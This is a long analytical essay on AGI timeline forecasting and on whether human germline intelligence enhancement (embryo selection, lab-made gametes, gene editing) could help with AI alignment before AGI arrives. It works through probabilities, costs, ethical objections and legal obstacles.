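Equal weights are only a convenient choice. Someone who trusts the early forecast most might weight the early, middle and late forecasts at 60%, 30% and 10%. That raises the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 to 43%. It also lowers the chance that AGI arrives after 2046, more than 20 years away, but only to 16%.

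The chance of ten years passing without AGI was 10% under the early forecast, 56% under the middle one and 79% under the late one. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2036, we should multiply each forecast's weight by its chance, then rescale the weights to total 100%. They become about 7%, 39% and 55% (these add up to 101% because of rounding).

The median would then be about 18 years away, in late 2054. Ten years of waiting would have moved that date 18 years later, even though none of the three forecasts had changed, because the wait would have shown that the early forecast was probably wrong. The mixture's hazard rate would also fall over those ten years, from nearly 10% to about 5%.

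### What the mixture leaves out

The most important omission is that real hazard rates change. Benson-Tilsen asked Demski why AGI wouldn't be like drawing a ball from an urn each year with the same 10% chance of success. Demski replied that the chance should fall sharply after about 2030, as growth in computing power slows. If AGI still looked far off by then, that would also be evidence against the methods.

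This affects how much people should learn from waiting. Suppose the early forecaster expects a 21% chance of AGI each year until the end of 2030 and only 5% a year afterwards. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 stays the same, but its absence at the end of 2036 would be less surprising, so the early forecast would keep a weight of about 18% instead of 7%.

Hazard rates could also rise. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, AGI may be more likely to arrive in 2028 than in 2027, but a constant rate always makes the coming year the most likely one. A constant rate also implies that AGI will eventually arrive, although a war, a permanent ban or some unknown barrier could prevent it. And the mixture treats AGI as a single event, even though the forecasts behind its three medians define it differently.

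The mixture also leaves out warning signs, because the only thing people learn in it is whether AGI has arrived. People will actually see whether AI takes over parts of research, and they can change the weights long before ten years have passed.

### What should change a forecast

Evidence is most useful when the early and late forecasts predict different things. Both predict that AI will get higher scores on existing tests, so higher scores do little to separate them. These observations would do more:

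| Observation | Which way to move | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The length of real research task that AI agents can complete keeps doubling at least every seven months through 2027 | Earlier | Skill at tidy tasks is carrying over to ordinary work |
| METR repeats its assessment at several companies, with evidence outsiders can check, and finds progress still accelerating | Earlier | Shortages of chips and good ideas aren't stopping the research loop |
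| Mathematicians start building theories on concepts that AI came up with | Earlier | AI has an ability that Benson-Tilsen thought it lacked |
| An automated coder arrives, but a year later models are improving no faster than before | Later | Coding wasn't the main thing limiting research |
| The gap between AI's performance on METR's tasks and on employers' own tasks keeps growing | Later | Measured trends exaggerate progress towards AGI |
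| Investors cut spending before 2030 while AI still needs people to direct its research | Later | Computing power grows more slowly, so each further step takes longer |
| Governments enforce limits on large training runs | Later for the actual date | AGI may be feasible before anyone has permission to build it |

Forecasters should write down how likely each observation is under each forecast before they know the result. Otherwise they may be tempted to decide afterwards that they expected whatever happened.

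One impressive model should usually change a forecast only slightly. Suppose a certain kind of surprisingly good model has a 60% chance of appearing within six months if the early forecast is right, 45% if the middle one is, and 30% if the late one is. If it appears, the weights on the three forecasts become 44%, 33% and 22%, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 rises from 30% to 36%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 25%.

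These changes have to balance. The model has a 45% chance of appearing, so the weighted average of 36% if it appears and 25% if it doesn't is still 30%. A forecaster who expects the next release to move their date earlier should have moved it already. Releases make headlines, so people can easily raise their forecast after each one and forget to lower it after quiet months. In the mixture, if 2027 passes without AGI or any other news, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 falls from 30% to 23%.

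The AI Futures Project has mostly followed this rule. When a reader asked in August whether OpenAI's Astra model had affected its forecast, one of the forecasters said no, because they already expected increasingly powerful models every few months. When the group moved its dates earlier in its spring 2026 update, it also reminded readers that it had promised to move them in both directions.

Developers also publicize a new model's best results at release, while its weaknesses take longer to find. A forecaster who treated the jump with Claude Mythos Preview as a new trend would have moved their date too far. METR's November assessment justified a larger change in forecasts than any single release because it found a change of pace that had lasted about a year. Even so, a second assessment with similar results at another company would be more useful evidence than another record-breaking model.

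## Why would germline engineering take decades to help?

Under a broad forecast, there is a real chance that AGI is decades away. Some people who fear AGI want to use that time to make humans more intelligent, and their main proposal is germline engineering. Parents can already buy its weakest form, but a child conceived that way in 2027 could start doing research only in about 2050. The stronger forms depend on inventions that nobody has made yet.

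### Why anyone wants smarter humans

Benson-Tilsen thinks that alignment, or making an AI pursue the goals its makers intended, is too hard for today's people. In his *FAQ*, he compares it to giving the ancient Greeks 15 years to reach the moon, and suggests that aligning AGI is harder. He thinks progress depends more on insight than on money, so he wants there to be people who are much better at having insights. They might solve alignment or find another way to avoid disaster, such as a lasting ban on AGI.

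Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a target of many people with abilities seven standard deviations above average. A standard deviation is 15 points on the IQ scale, so the target is equivalent to an IQ of 205, far beyond what tests can measure. If ability follows a bell curve, about one person in a trillion would reach that level, and probably nobody ever has.

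One reader of Benson-Tilsen's post *New cause area* thought it more practical to work on alignment directly, and warned that extremely intelligent people could also have bad aims. Another said that a charity can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point by reducing lead poisoning. Benson-Tilsen supports that work, but doesn't expect it to do much for the abilities of the most able people. His reply is fair if solving alignment takes a few extraordinarily able people, but nobody knows whether it does, and a larger number of excellent researchers might do just as well.

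### Choosing among embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs and can test a few cells from each embryo. A company then gives each embryo a polygenic score, which adds up thousands of small genetic effects, and the parents choose which embryo to implant. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) describes one such company, Herasight, which screens for IQ, height and longevity as well as disease.

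The expected gain in IQ points from choosing the highest-scoring embryo is roughly

15 × *E* × √(*r*/2)

where *E* is how far the best of several random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The other input, *r*, is the share of the population's variation in intelligence that the score can predict from a person's own genes. The formula halves it because embryos from the same parents have only half as much genetic variation as the population.

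Gusev's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts *r* at 4.9% for published scores and at 14% for the best possible score of this kind. Herasight claims a gain of six points from five embryos, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, whose author declares conflicts of interest. That gain would require an *r* of about 24%.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain if *r* is 4.9% | Gain if *r* is 14% | Gain if *r* is 24% |
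|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 points | 4.6 points | 6.0 points |
| 10 | 3.6 points | 6.1 points | 8.0 points |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 10.0 points | 13.0 points |
| 1,000 | 7.6 points | 12.9 points | 16.8 points |

An earlier independent estimate, by Karavani and colleagues in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), was about 2.5 points.

Herasight's claim is possible. Large genetic studies often use short intelligence tests, whose errors make genes look less predictive than they are. If only 60% of the variation in test results reflects lasting differences in ability, a limit of 14% for test results becomes about 23% for ability itself. But Herasight's score would then already have to be about as good as such a score can get. Customers may struggle to check the claim, because these companies face few requirements to be open about the studies behind their services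 (Live Science, 2026).

Even eight points is only about half a standard deviation. Gusev says one person's results on two tests taken a month apart differ by that much on average, and considers ten healthy embryos an optimistic number. No child selected for intelligence is old enough yet to show whether the predictions hold. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast cancer scores, found that differences between embryos were usually modest and didn't support using such scores alone in routine care.

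### Making eggs and sperm in the laboratory

In vitro gametogenesis means making eggs or sperm in the laboratory, ideally from ordinary cells such as skin or blood. It could give couples far more embryos to choose from. It already works in mice. In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi and colleagues turned skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs, which produced healthy pups.

The human version is incomplete. Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) describes turning blood cells into stem cells and growing these into miniature ovaries that contain early eggs. These eggs had entered meiosis, the cell division that leaves an egg with one set of chromosomes instead of two, but they still have to mature.

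Research on making sperm is at a similar stage. EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* reports that some of the cells began meiosis but couldn't mature fully. Paterna Biosciences (2026) has grown working human sperm outside the body and used them to make embryos, but its method starts from testicular tissue. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) expects the method to need years more research and regulation.

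A team in Oregon tried a different method in 2025. They replaced the nucleus of a donated human egg with that of a skin cell, then forced it to divide early so that it would lose half its chromosomes, according to Scimex's *Human eggs made from skin cells can be fertilised*. They made and fertilised 82 eggs. Only 9% developed to day six, when the experiment ended, and these embryos had abnormal chromosomes, according to Science Media Centre Spain (2025). The review *In vitro gametogenesis* reports that a similar method in mice led to live births from at most 3.7% of transferred embryos.

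EMJ's *Human Skin Cells Become Eggs in Lab* puts clinical use of the Oregon method at least a decade away. The method could one day help women who have no usable eggs, but each new egg uses up a donated one, so it can't supply thousands of embryos, though the stem-cell method might.

Selecting from a thousand embryos would still add only about 13 points, even with the best score that Gusev thinks possible. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) estimate that each couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to shift a trait by one standard deviation, and they doubt that society would accept this.

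### Selecting again and again

Laboratory-made eggs and sperm would matter more if scientists could select repeatedly without waiting for children to grow up. They would take cells from the parents, put them through meiosis in a dish to shuffle the genes, keep the cells with the best scores, combine those and start again. Animal breeders do much the same but must wait for each generation to mature. Benson-Tilsen thinks the whole process could take a few months once the technique exists.

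He calculates that this could raise a polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations. If the score predicts one ninth of the variation in IQ, its correlation with IQ is √(1/9), or one third, so raising the score by ten standard deviations gives an expected IQ gain of 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. With Gusev's figure of 4.9% for published scores, the correlation is 0.22 and the expected gain is about 33 points.

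Both figures are very large, but even the larger is less than half of the seven standard deviations he wants. The rest would have to come from better scores, exceptional parents or luck. If the 50-point estimate is right and intelligence follows a bell curve, about one in 20,000 of these children would reach seven standard deviations, or about 50 in a million. Benson-Tilsen wants many parents to use the technology partly because wisdom and creativity may be harder to raise than intelligence, so people with all three would have to arise by chance.

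The calculation also assumes that genetic effects keep adding up far outside the measured range. A study of a million people includes almost nobody whose score is more than five standard deviations from the average, so it can't show what happens at ten. Visscher and colleagues warn that very large genetic changes to a trait are likely to be harmful on average.

Nobody can yet run this cycle with human cells. Benson-Tilsen thinks the main bottleneck is the epigenome, the chemical marks that control which genes are active. Eggs and sperm acquire the right marks as they develop naturally, but cells that have spent months in a dish may not have them, and an embryo with the wrong marks may not develop properly. His *Methods for strong human germline engineering* describes several ways around this that he thinks could plausibly work within two decades.

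### Editing many genes

Editing changes chosen letters of DNA directly, so it doesn't depend on finding a lucky combination. In 2020 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University used the editing tool CRISPR to cut a gene in human embryos, and in about half of them the repair failed, sometimes destroying a whole chromosome. In June 2026 the same team reported much better results with base editing, which changes single letters without cutting through both strands of the DNA. They changed two genes in the same embryo without that kind of damage, but some embryos were mosaics, with the edits in only some of their cells (Zimmer, 2026).

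Egli thought scientists could probably edit three or four genes together, perhaps five, before reaching a limit. diyhpl.us' *Human embryo genetic engineering technology platform* claims that hundreds of edits are possible today. That may be closer to the truth for cells in a dish, which scientists could edit in stages and check before using. But they would still need to turn an edited cell into a healthy embryo, which brings back the problem of the epigenome.

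Visscher and colleagues calculated how much gene editing could reduce disease risk if it worked perfectly. Editing ten variants would cut the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to under 0.6%, and that of coronary artery disease from 6% to 0.1%. They expect editing tens or hundreds of variants to become technically possible in about 30 years. For now, scientists mostly don't know which variants cause disease and which only sit near the ones that do. If two of the ten heart disease edits hit the wrong variants, a 32-fold reduction in risk could shrink to less than tenfold. *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), a reply by other scientists published with their paper, called the risks considerable and the benefits uncertain.

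Raising intelligence would take many more edits, because it has no known common variants with effects as large as those. A typical variant shifts a trait by less than about 1% of a standard deviation, which is 0.15 IQ points. If every edit added that much, Egli's five would add less than one point and 100 edits would add 15. Reaching even Benson-Tilsen's 50 points would take more than 300 edits, all to the right variants.

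Cloning an exceptionally able person would not require knowing which genes matter. Gwern's *Embryo selection* estimates an immediate gain of three to four standard deviations from the best possible donor. But cloning is illegal in many places, scientists have barely studied it in humans, and few parents would want a child genetically related to at most one of them. Repeating it gains nothing, since a clone can't have better genes than the donor.

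### The calendar

Suppose children are born one year after conception and start doing research 22 years later. For the last two columns of the table, suppose also that these researchers invent a better method after ten years of work.

| First method ready | First children born | They start research | Their better method is ready | Its first children start research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2028 | 2050 | 2060 | 2083 |
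| 2032 | 2033 | 2055 | 2065 | 2088 |
| 2042 | 2043 | 2065 | 2075 | 2098 |

Only embryo selection can be ready by 2027, and the few IQ points it adds won't produce a new kind of researcher. A strong method by 2032 would need several breakthroughs in quick succession. The 2042 date fits Benson-Tilsen's estimate of two decades. Visscher and colleagues expect large-scale editing to take 30 years, which would put the first researchers it produces in the late 2070s.

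Money could speed up the laboratory work. More teams could study the epigenome at the same time, and more volunteers could take longer intelligence tests and give DNA samples, which would improve the polygenic scores. The US government doesn't fund research on human embryos, so private money may make an unusually large difference there. AI could help identify which variants cause a trait, and suggest and analyse experiments. But some of those experiments can't go faster than natural development. Conception says it has found no useful shortcuts in egg development and has to copy the natural sequence as closely as possible.

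Nothing will do much to shorten pregnancy or childhood. If a strong method takes 15 years to develop, the first people born using it would start work as researchers 38 years after development begins. Developing the method twice as fast would cut that to about 30 years, and developing it instantly would still leave 23. Excellent teaching might get some of them into research at 18 instead of 22, saving four years. They could take longer to do their best work, and the first group would probably be small.

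### What objections could add to the wait

Many gene variants affect several traits, so selecting for one trait can change others. For example, variants linked to higher intelligence are also linked to anorexia. Astral Codex Ten replies that parents would be delighted if a child born without genetic selection turned out to be brilliant, despite the slightly higher risk of anorexia. It adds that most known genetic links between diseases are harmless or helpful.

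This is a good defence of choosing among ten natural embryos, any of which the parents might have had anyway, but a poor defence of creating a genome unlike any that has existed. Visscher and colleagues suggest that one could limit editing to combinations of protective variants that already occur in living people. That rule would make editing safer, but if applied to intelligence it would probably forbid Benson-Tilsen's target, since it's likely that nobody alive has reached it.

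Ana Iltis, a bioethicist quoted by Zimmer, warns that some harm from editing might not appear until after birth. Testing for it properly would take years. If regulators allowed a small first group and waited until those children were five, wider use would be delayed by about six years. If they waited until the children were adults, the delay would be nearly 20 years, and if the method were ready in 2042, the first large group of researchers born through it would start work in the 2080s.

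Consent is a different kind of objection because evidence can't settle it. A child can't agree to the changes and may pass them on to their own children. Supporters answer that nobody consents to their genes and that parents already make choices that shape a child's life. Benson-Tilsen adds that parents could choose genes for good health. These replies justify some parental choice, but not taking a serious risk with someone else's body for the sake of AI safety. That limit is a reason for a higher safety standard and longer testing.

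Visscher and colleagues calculated that germline editing would make disease risk more unequal at first, and that inequality would fall only after more than half the population had edited genomes. Another source of inequality is that polygenic scores work best for people of European ancestry. Herasight claims that choosing among five embryos cuts the risk of diabetes by 47% for a European family and 29% for an African one.

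Astral Codex Ten expects prices to fall because the cost of sequencing a genome has dropped from about $100 million in 2000 to around $100. But IVF still costs about $15,000 in the US, only slightly less than it did 25 years ago. Public funding could widen access, though a government that insisted on equal access from the start might delay the first births by several years.

The word "eugenics" recalls forced sterilisation and, under the Nazis, mass murder. Visscher and colleagues think a democratic country can avoid repeating this if parents make the choice themselves and counsellors don't push them towards an answer. Benson-Tilsen takes a similar position and opposes pressuring anyone to have a particular kind of child for humanity's benefit.

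One of his critics answered that whoever invents a technology doesn't get to decide how societies use it. If one country adopted genetic enhancement and its neighbour banned it, people in the first might come to treat people in the second as inferior. Benson-Tilsen expects the two groups to overlap so much that no clear line would form. That is plausible if the gains are small, but much less so if the technology works as well as he hopes. Governments might also allow enhancement for fear of falling behind countries where it has more support. In one international survey, 64% of people in India supported editing embryos for intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed.

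The law already reflects many of these worries. Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted* points out that dozens of countries and an international treaty prohibit heritable editing. China imprisoned He Jiankui for three years after he announced in 2018 the first babies born from edited embryos. Many countries also limit embryo testing to serious diseases, but US companies can sell intelligence scores for embryos.

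Legal reform could take a decade or more. It would delay germline engineering by that full time if lawmakers waited for proof of safety before starting, but not at all if they changed the law while scientists were still developing the method. A badly run early trial could cause an even longer delay, since the reaction to one scandal might halt research in several countries for years.

### Would it be faster to help adults?

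Enhancing the intelligence of adults would avoid the 23-year wait, and adults can consent. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this would be better, but argues that methods for adults probably wouldn't arrive sooner without a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. His overview considers several such methods.

| Method | How it might work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Editing brain cells | Give adult brain cells variants linked to higher IQ | Many cells don't receive the edits, and many of the genes matter only in childhood; his optimistic limit is two to three standard deviations |
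| Brain implants | Add fast connections between distant parts of the brain | Current implants make fewer than 10,000 connections, and he thinks a large effect needs over a million |
| Linking two brains | Let two people exchange signals directly | It may need far fewer connections, but might not improve hard thinking much |
| Transplanting neurons | Add more than 100 million neurons grown in the laboratory | Surgeons would have to get them to connect usefully with a finished brain |
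| Drugs | Restore a childlike ability to learn, for example | Nobody has found a drug that does this, and the brain may have lost some connections for good |

Brain tissue transplants have made some progress. *Human brain tissue grows and connects inside engineered mice* (Delange, 2026) describes human tissue that connected to the nervous systems of mice engineered to lack a cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. Filling that empty space is a different task from improving a working adult brain, and the experiment provides little evidence about intelligence. Editing brain cells to treat disease likewise differs from editing them to raise ability. Visscher and colleagues say it is unknown whether editing in adults will ever work for traits that depend on many genes in tissue as hard to reach as the brain.

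Benson-Tilsen's best argument is that geneticists can learn which variants go with intelligence by studying people who are already alive. By contrast, testing a brain implant in one volunteer takes a year and yields one result, which may partly reflect practice at taking tests. Researchers can use animals to check whether an implant is safe, but can't learn much about human reasoning from them. Each new design may take years, and nobody knows how many would be needed.

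Still, the 23-year wait gives adult methods a long head start. A germline method ready in 2042 would produce its first researchers in 2065, so an adult project that began in 2027 would have 38 years to match it, enough for nine four-year rounds of development. Brain implants need a hundredfold increase in connections. If each tenfold step took five years, the hardware would be ready in 2037, leaving almost three decades to work out how to use it. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, so engineers would have to solve that problem first.

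Adult methods could also be useful even if they were much weaker. A germline project starts with children of roughly their parents' ability, but an adult project could choose volunteers who are already outstanding researchers. About one person in 30,000 is four standard deviations above average, or roughly 250,000 people worldwide. If brain editing added two standard deviations, it would raise someone in that group to six, near Benson-Tilsen's target. The gain might be smaller for people who are already exceptional, and few of them would volunteer for risky brain surgery, but a project would need only a few hundred.

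Benson-Tilsen also holds the two approaches to different standards. He says germline engineering probably doesn't need a full test from embryo to adult, because billions of people have already developed that way naturally. But none of them had scores ten standard deviations above average. If developers had to raise one group of children to check a method before improving it, each round would take at least a decade, far longer than a round of work on implants.

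His claim is therefore more convincing about the chance of success than about speed. Germline engineering has a fairly clear list of problems to solve, while every adult method might fail completely. But if an adult method does work, it could easily come first, even without a Manhattan Project. AI that speeds up research would favour adult methods further, because it could shorten the experiments that account for most of their delay. Most of the delay in germline engineering is the time children take to grow up.

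## Is a decades-long project worth starting if AGI may come first?

Suppose a strong method of germline engineering is ready in 2032, which would be remarkably fast, and AGI arrives in 2040. The oldest children born through it would be seven, too young to help align an AI, and the project's money would probably have done more good elsewhere in AI safety. Benson-Tilsen accepts most of this. In his *FAQ* he says that if AGI comes within 15 years, the technology is "almost totally useless" against its risks. The illustrative mixture of three forecasts gives a 61% chance that AGI comes that soon.

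### How much time each forecast leaves

The table gives the chance that AGI hasn't arrived by the end of each year listed, with LEAP's probability again spread evenly within each period.

| By the end of | What could have happened by then | Mixture | LEAP's median expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | Children from today's embryo selection start research | 28% | 60% |
| 2055 | Children from a strong method ready in 2032 start research | 23% | 53% |
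| 2065 | Children from a strong method ready in 2042 start research | 17% | 40% |
| 2075 | The 2065 group has worked for ten years | 13% | 34% |

The first row makes the project look more promising than it is, because today's embryo selection adds only a few IQ points. The last row matters most, since even brilliant people would need years to solve a problem that no one before them could. The project reaches that stage before AGI in about one case in eight under the mixture, and in one case in three under LEAP's forecast.

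Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 gave only about a 10% chance that AGI would arrive after 2050, and he has since moved his dates earlier. Someone certain of the mixture's early forecast, which has its median at the end of 2029, would put the chance of reaching the end of 2075 without AGI at about 1 in 80,000. That person should ignore germline engineering as a response to AGI. Anyone less certain has to decide how much a small chance of it being ready in time is worth.

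### What a ten-year head start is worth

Benson-Tilsen's main reply is about speed. Scientists will make some progress on the technology anyway, so people worried about AI should ask what they would gain by accelerating it. Suppose that enhanced people would save the world in 50 years, and that extra effort now would bring this forward to 40. The effort makes a difference only if AGI would have arrived between those dates. With a constant hazard rate of *h* a year, the chance of that is

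(1 − *h*)<sup>40</sup> − (1 − *h*)<sup>50</sup>

| Hazard rate | Median wait for AGI | Chance that AGI arrives between years 40 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 6.4% |
| 2% | 34 years | 8.2% |
| 3% | 23 years | 7.8% |
| 5% | 14 years | 5.2% |
| 10% | 7 years | 1.0% |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.01% |

Benson-Tilsen uses the 5% and 10% rows to argue that even people who expect AGI soon should see some value in the project. The benefit is greatest at a hazard rate of just over 2% a year. It is smaller at much lower rates because ten extra years of exposure add less risk, and at much higher rates because AGI almost certainly comes before anyone is ready.

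The head start's benefit is about 4% under the mixture and about 6% under LEAP's forecast. Nearly two thirds of the mixture's benefit comes from the late forecast, and almost all the rest comes from the middle one. Weighting the early, middle and late forecasts at 60%, 30% and 10% still leaves a benefit of about 2%. So someone who thinks AGI will probably come soon can still value the head start, as long as they give the later dates some probability.

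Benson-Tilsen worked through a more detailed version in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), where enhanced people have no chance of solving alignment for the first 20 years after the method exists. They must then complete ten research stages in sequence, each taking two years on average. With a 5% hazard rate, having the method in 5 years instead of 10 lowers the risk of disaster by 2.3 percentage points, and having it in 5 years instead of 15 lowers the risk by 4.2 points. The mixture gives slightly smaller benefits of 2.0 and 3.6 points.

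But in this model, even if the method is ready in 5 years, the enhanced people finish before AGI arrives only about 10% of the time.

### Does the head start really prevent disasters?

The 4% is the chance that AGI arrives during the ten years gained. It equals the cut in existential risk only if AGI would otherwise be a catastrophe. Benson-Tilsen assumes this in his 2022 model for simplicity and tells readers to scale the results down. Someone who thinks AGI has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe would divide the results by five.

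If AGI would be safe, waiting for it is also harmful. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the danger grows daily. The decision depends partly on whether a more skilful surgeon will be available later. Benson-Tilsen's proposal is like raising that surgeon from birth, which would suit only a patient who could wait about 40 years.

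**Would more intelligent people prevent a catastrophe?** In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen argues that human intelligence amplification (HIA) should help safety researchers more than it helps people trying to build AGI, because good outcomes usually take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. He also thinks, like Demski, that safety researchers may get no second attempt, so they would have to get the theory right beforehand.

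He also hopes that greater numbers would change minds. A researcher can dismiss today's critics as people who don't understand AI. That would be harder to do if the critics included nearly everyone in a large group of people who were clearly more able and better informed about AI, and they said that building AGI was too dangerous.

A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* wrote that several million people already have IQs above 145, and that nearly all of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are not trying to reduce the risks of AI. The commenter concluded that intelligence does surprisingly little to improve people's judgement about which problems matter. Benson-Tilsen called this a good question and suggested that the commenter's point made other traits and a good upbringing more important.

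The objection shows that we can't expect most enhanced people to choose this work, but it is weaker evidence about how much the few who chose it would achieve. If Benson-Tilsen is right that alignment needs a small number of extraordinary thinkers, it might be enough if even one in a thousand enhanced people chose this work, but only if many parents used the technology.

Benson-Tilsen guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could produce a strong method within 5 to 10 years. The children would then have to grow up, and he expects slow uptake and regulatory obstacles. Philanthropists are spending far less than that. According to *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $2–4 million in 2026 to all projects on human enhancement and empowerment. At $4 million a year, spending even his lower figure would take 50 years.

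Another commenter guessed that the technology itself would take about 50 years, because researchers would want a lightly modified generation to reach adulthood before they tried anything stronger. They admitted this was little more than a wild guess. If the guess is roughly right, money can't shorten most of the delay. Saving two or three years seems more realistic than saving ten, unless a government or a very rich donor takes up the project.

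*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists 14 common mistakes, including the assumption that the inputs to AI will keep growing at the same rate. If their growth slows, the hazard rate should fall, which would help the project. Suppose the rate is 10% a year for six years and 2% a year afterwards. The ten-year head start is then worth 4.9%, nearly five times as much as with a constant 10%. There is only a 53% chance that the first six years pass without AGI, but if they do, there is a good chance of several more decades without it.

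The rate could also rise. A hazard rate of 5% for 20 years and 10% afterwards would reduce the benefit from 5.2% to 2.8%.

A related problem is that the project can succeed only if AGI comes late, and in that case everyone else has more time too. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that if AI research isn't fully automated until around 2045, today's AI safety community will have had 20 more years to improve its understanding and build resources. By then it may have solved alignment or found that AGI is easier to control than it feared. Benson-Tilsen would answer that the field is short of insight, which more years of work by ordinary people may not supply. Still, catastrophe is presumably less likely if AGI comes late, and an estimate of the project's benefit should use that lower probability.

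### Could enhanced people make things worse?

Benson-Tilsen takes this possibility seriously and has listed many ways it could happen, although he doesn't believe all of them. Many enhanced people might join AI companies, which pay well and offer technical puzzles that attract clever people. AI research also benefits more from extra talent than alignment does, because many people can work on it at once and quickly see whether their ideas work. Persuading politicians to regulate AI takes patience and legwork, so a new generation of geniuses might hardly speed it up.

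He divides AI research into "Red" work, such as huge training runs, and "Blue" work, which is more theoretical and needs little computing power. Governments can look for large data centres, but they would struggle to detect a few people developing new ideas on ordinary computers. Blue research would also gain the most from brilliant minds, so enhanced people could speed up the work that a ban would be least able to stop.

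He replies that most leaders of AI research don't want to die, so smarter leaders should recognise the danger sooner. This is a weak reply because the people who run AI companies are already unusually able, and many of them have warned about the risks. They carry on anyway, partly because each expects a competitor to carry on too.

If enhanced people hastened AGI, the harm would depend on what would have happened without them. If AGI was certain to be disastrous without them, the disaster would come some years earlier. But suppose ordinary researchers would have solved alignment in 2080, just before AGI arrived. If enhanced people brought AGI forward to 2070, before alignment was solved, they would cause a catastrophe that would otherwise not have happened.

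### An example with the guesses filled in

The next table multiplies these factors together. The guesses are only illustrations, and both columns use the mixture of three forecasts.

| Step | Cautious guess | Favourable guess |
|---|---|---|
| Time gained | 3 years (from year 50 to year 47) | 10 years (from year 50 to year 40) |
| Chance that AGI arrives in that time | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Chance that it would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe | 30% | 90% |
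| Chance that enhanced people would prevent the catastrophe | 30% | 60% |
| Reduction for any catastrophes they cause | One third | One tenth |
| Overall cut in existential risk | 0.07% | 2.0% |

Someone who shares Benson-Tilsen's views on alignment might choose numbers like those in the second column. The assumptions in the first column aren't especially unfavorable to the project, since they give enhanced people a 30% chance of preventing a catastrophe. But the result is about one-sixtieth of the 4% from the simple calculation.

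A cut of 0.07% could still be valuable. With 8 billion people alive, it would save about 5 million lives on average. If gaining the three years cost $1 billion, that would be about $200 per life, even without counting future generations.

That looks like a bargain, but other ways of reducing the risk from AI look just as cheap in this kind of calculation, so a donor can't use it to choose among them. Enhanced people could also cause more catastrophes than they prevent, in which case the same enormous stakes would make the project a terrible idea.

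One commenter on *New cause area* found Benson-Tilsen's argument about a ten-year head start only partly convincing, and recommended human enhancement as a "secondary strategy", a hedge that deserves some funding. That seems about right for someone whose AGI forecast covers a wide range of dates. The chance of success is too small for the project to be the main response to AGI, but large enough that a few million dollars a year isn't obviously wasted. Someone who is 95% sure of AGI by 2035 has little reason to fund the project on these grounds.

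### Would a pause give the project time?

When a reader asked Benson-Tilsen whether he was relying on AGI being far away or on a pause in its development, he answered "Both." He also thinks a pause needs a project like this. Governments might stop AI development for ten years, but the danger would return afterward if nobody had used the time to find a lasting solution. If only one long-term solution exists, he argues, reaching it a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

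That is correct as arithmetic, but the pause would have to be long to matter much. If all progress towards AGI stopped for ten years from the end of 2028 and then resumed where it left off, the chance of reaching year 40 without AGI would rise from 17% to 23% under the mixture, and the value of the ten-year head start from 4% to 6%. A pause of a few months would make almost no difference to a project that takes 38 years.

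Progress also probably wouldn't stop completely. Benson-Tilsen hopes that a ban could end Red research but doubts that it could end Blue research. Such a ban would delay AGI without removing the danger, and a slow project would be most useful in that situation. But the ban would also leave open Blue research, the route to AGI that enhanced people might speed up most.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of a halt to AI development, has long suggested using the extra time to make people more intelligent. But according to a commenter on the *FAQ*, he would probably choose gene therapy for adults, because babies would take too long to grow up.

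### Would it weaken the motive to build AGI?

People often justify building AGI by saying it will cure diseases, extend lives and make everyone richer. Benson-Tilsen thinks this argument would be less persuasive if there were a credible plan to get the same benefits from millions of human geniuses. But he thinks the effect is probably not very large, since many people who work on AI want money, power or status and would find another justification.

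The timing makes the effect look smaller still. AI companies already have customers, while enhanced researchers might not start work until 2065, too late for someone with cancer today to accept them as a substitute. The plan could even have the opposite effect. Benson-Tilsen's own list of dangers includes AI developers hurrying to finish before enhanced people could replace or stop them, and governments racing to build AGI because a rival country was enhancing its children. There is too little evidence to give either effect much weight.

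### Does it matter that so few people work on it?

Benson-Tilsen asks whether a person would rather be the 3,000th to work on AI safety or the third to work on accelerating human intelligence amplification. The first people in a field can often make the easiest and most useful contributions. One reader added that the project wouldn't draw many people away from AI safety, because most geneticists wouldn't have worked on it. The project would still compete with AI safety for the same donors.

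But a field can be small because progress in it is difficult. Another reader thought forecasts of AGI had almost no effect on this research, and blamed the law and social stigma instead. Benson-Tilsen replied that tens of people had told him AGI was a main reason, or the main one, they didn't expect the technology to help. Both may be right, in which case persuading donors that AGI is further away would bring in some money, but laws and public opinion would limit what that money could achieve.

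### What if AGI comes first and goes well?

The commenter who recommended enhancement as a hedge also suggested aligning AI first, then using it to develop biotechnology faster and more safely. Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment is too hard for that to work. But if it does work, starting germline engineering early will have saved very little time.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect roughly a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. At ten times the present speed, 15 years of laboratory work would take 18 months. A donor who had spent a fortune to shorten that work by five years would then have brought the result forward by only six months.

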